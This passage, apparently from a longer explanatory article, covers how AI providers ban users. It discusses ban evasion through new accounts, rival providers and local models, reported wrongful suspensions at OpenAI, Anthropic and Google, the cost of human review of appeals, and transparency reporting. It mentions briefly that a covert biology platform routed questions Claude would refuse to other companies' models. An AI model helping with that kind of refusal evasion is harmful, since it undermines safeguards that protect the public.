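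60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

The provider has identified 90 of them, but the true number is probably higher, because someone who changed both card and habits would escape both searches.

OpenAI has made it harder for banned users to return. Since about 2 November 2026, it has limited how many paid accounts can share one device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). The limit is a greater obstacle to a person with one laptop than to a reseller who can buy cards and virtual machines in bulk. It doesn't affect someone who returns with a free account, and it may inconvenience a family that shares a computer.

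Moving to another provider is easier still, since the new company usually doesn't know about the ban. The covert biology platform used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse, and the hacker who broke into 600 firewalls used at least two companies' models from the start. Providers already warn each other about organised groups, and they could also share a list of banned individuals. But then a mistake by one company would shut a person out of every service. If even a small share of 11.4 million bans were wrong, the list would contain many innocent people. Companies can share hashes of abuse images more safely because the hashes identify files rather than people.

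Nobody can ban a person from a model on their own computer. The closest evidence of how many banned users switch to such models is the earlier finding that people had downloaded deepfake models from Civitai almost 15 million times, but that doesn't show how many of them had first lost an account elsewhere. Downloadable models are some months behind the best commercial ones. That matters to a hacker who needs the strongest model, but hardly to a man who wants a fake nude picture of a colleague or a cruel message to a former partner. Bans on their own are therefore weakest against some of the harms that individuals most often commit.

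### Suspended without warning

Banned users most often complain that they don't know why they were banned. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, the developer hugodaniel describes asking one copy of Claude to write instructions for another, pasting the second copy's mistakes back to the first, and then losing access. The title gives the developer's guess at the cause.

OpenAI users reported a wave of account closures on 7 and 8 November 2026. Some who had paid $200 a month said they received no notice, according to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected unverified reports that others had lost access to saved chats. 机器之心 found that the closures seemed to affect mostly people who had resold free credits, shared accounts or turned subscriptions into unofficial API services.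 The closures also affected accounts bought at the lower prices OpenAI charges in Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt, and some people who said they had only used ChatGPT themselves.

The article suggested several causes, including a campaign against distillation and the new usage policy due on 20 November, but presented them as speculation. These reports come from people who lost access and chose to complain, so they can't show what share of the closures was mistaken. Resellers also have a reason to present themselves as ordinary users.

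In June 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It restored the accounts and emailed the people affected. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) recorded the incident as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes.

A person who is banned alone may wait much longer. 机器之心 describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer of more than three years said that every appeal had received only an automated reply upholding the decision. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, someone replying to another user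 suggested that an account still closed after a mass suspension probably needed an individual review.

Google's customers had a similar experience with OpenClaw. In *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained of losing access without an email or a grace period, and counted more than 25 replies in one thread about the same problem. Google then announced an automatic unban for all affected accounts. A mistaken ban that affects thousands of people shows up in a company's data and on social media within hours, but one that affects a single person looks like any other rejected appeal, so it can go unnoticed for the same reason that small cases of misuse do.

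### Would a human reviewer help?

Grimm (2026), a computer scientist, makes a more general argument against automatic punishment in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*. He examines his own experiences of moderation on Twitter in 2021, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and Pinterest in 2024. He asks whether each company gave him a voice (a hearing that took his reasons into account), left him able to act for himself, and treated him with dignity. He also asks whether each company was neutral and trustworthy, though he thinks judging this takes more than one case.

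He had written on Twitter that he looked forward to oil company executives facing the death penalty for genocide. Twitter removed the post and locked his account within seconds. The appeal form seemed to allow no more text than a tweet, and three days later he received a rejection, a template that nobody had filled in. He also calls OpenAI's moderation of DALL·E 2 "exhaustively punitive". This is one person's experience, and the OpenAI case predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how OpenAI treats users now. But his test of voice applies directly to the customer who received only automated replies.

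Neutrality is harder to judge from individual complaints. If OpenAI closed many Egyptian accounts, it may have been targeting foreigners who bought the cheaper subscription, but Egyptians who paid the normal local price may have lost their accounts too. Reversal rates by country and subscription type would help settle this.

Providers say they combine automation with human judgement. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight and safeguards against "erroneous or disproportionate outcomes". Users in the European Union can challenge certain decisions through an internal complaint system or an out-of-court settlement body. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, delete their account and export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. It says its replies are currently slower than normal.

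Having a person review every ban before it takes effect would be very expensive. At fifteen minutes each, 11.4 million bans would take 2.85 million hours, or six months of work for more than 3,000 people. Reviewing every appeal would be much cheaper. At the same rate, the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would take about 100,000 hours, or six months of work for about 110 people, at a company that took in more than $16 billion in that period. Spammers might start to appeal automatically if a person reviewed every appeal, but a provider could limit each account to one appeal and put paying or long-standing customers first.

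A reviewer also can't help much if the user doesn't know what accusation to answer. Providers have good reason to hide the signals that link accounts, since people running influence operations study them, but much less reason to withhold the rule they enforced. Telling someone "we closed your account because you connected it to an outside tool" doesn't help an influence operation, and it lets an honest user explain or stop.

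### What providers disclose

Anthropic discloses more about bans than OpenAI does. OpenAI's transparency page lists child abuse reports and government requests but gives no worldwide total of bans, appeals or reversals, so outsiders can't compare the 40 networks it acted against with the rest of its enforcement.

European law requires both companies to publish more detailed figures, but these can't show which company bans people more readily. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom chatbots, the developer forum and the video tool Sora, and only for users in the EU. It puts warnings in the same category as suspensions, so a reader could overestimate how many people lost access. The report may also count several actions against one piece of content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those features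 of Claude.ai that fall under the law.

Social networks report far more account enforcement. Grimm calculates from the EU's database that platforms reported more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations a month in the second half of 2025, and that Meta was responsible for the vast majority. Anthropic's 1.9 million bans a month in early 2026 would equal about a fifth of those terminations, but they cover the whole world, not just the EU.

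Anthropic already divides its child abuse reports by type and could do the same for bans. It could publish separate totals for categories such as unsupported locations, multiple accounts, spam, fraud and violence, along with the number of bans reversed in each. If it reversed 30% of bans for using outside tools and 1% of bans for fraud, readers would know which rule was more often applied to the wrong people.
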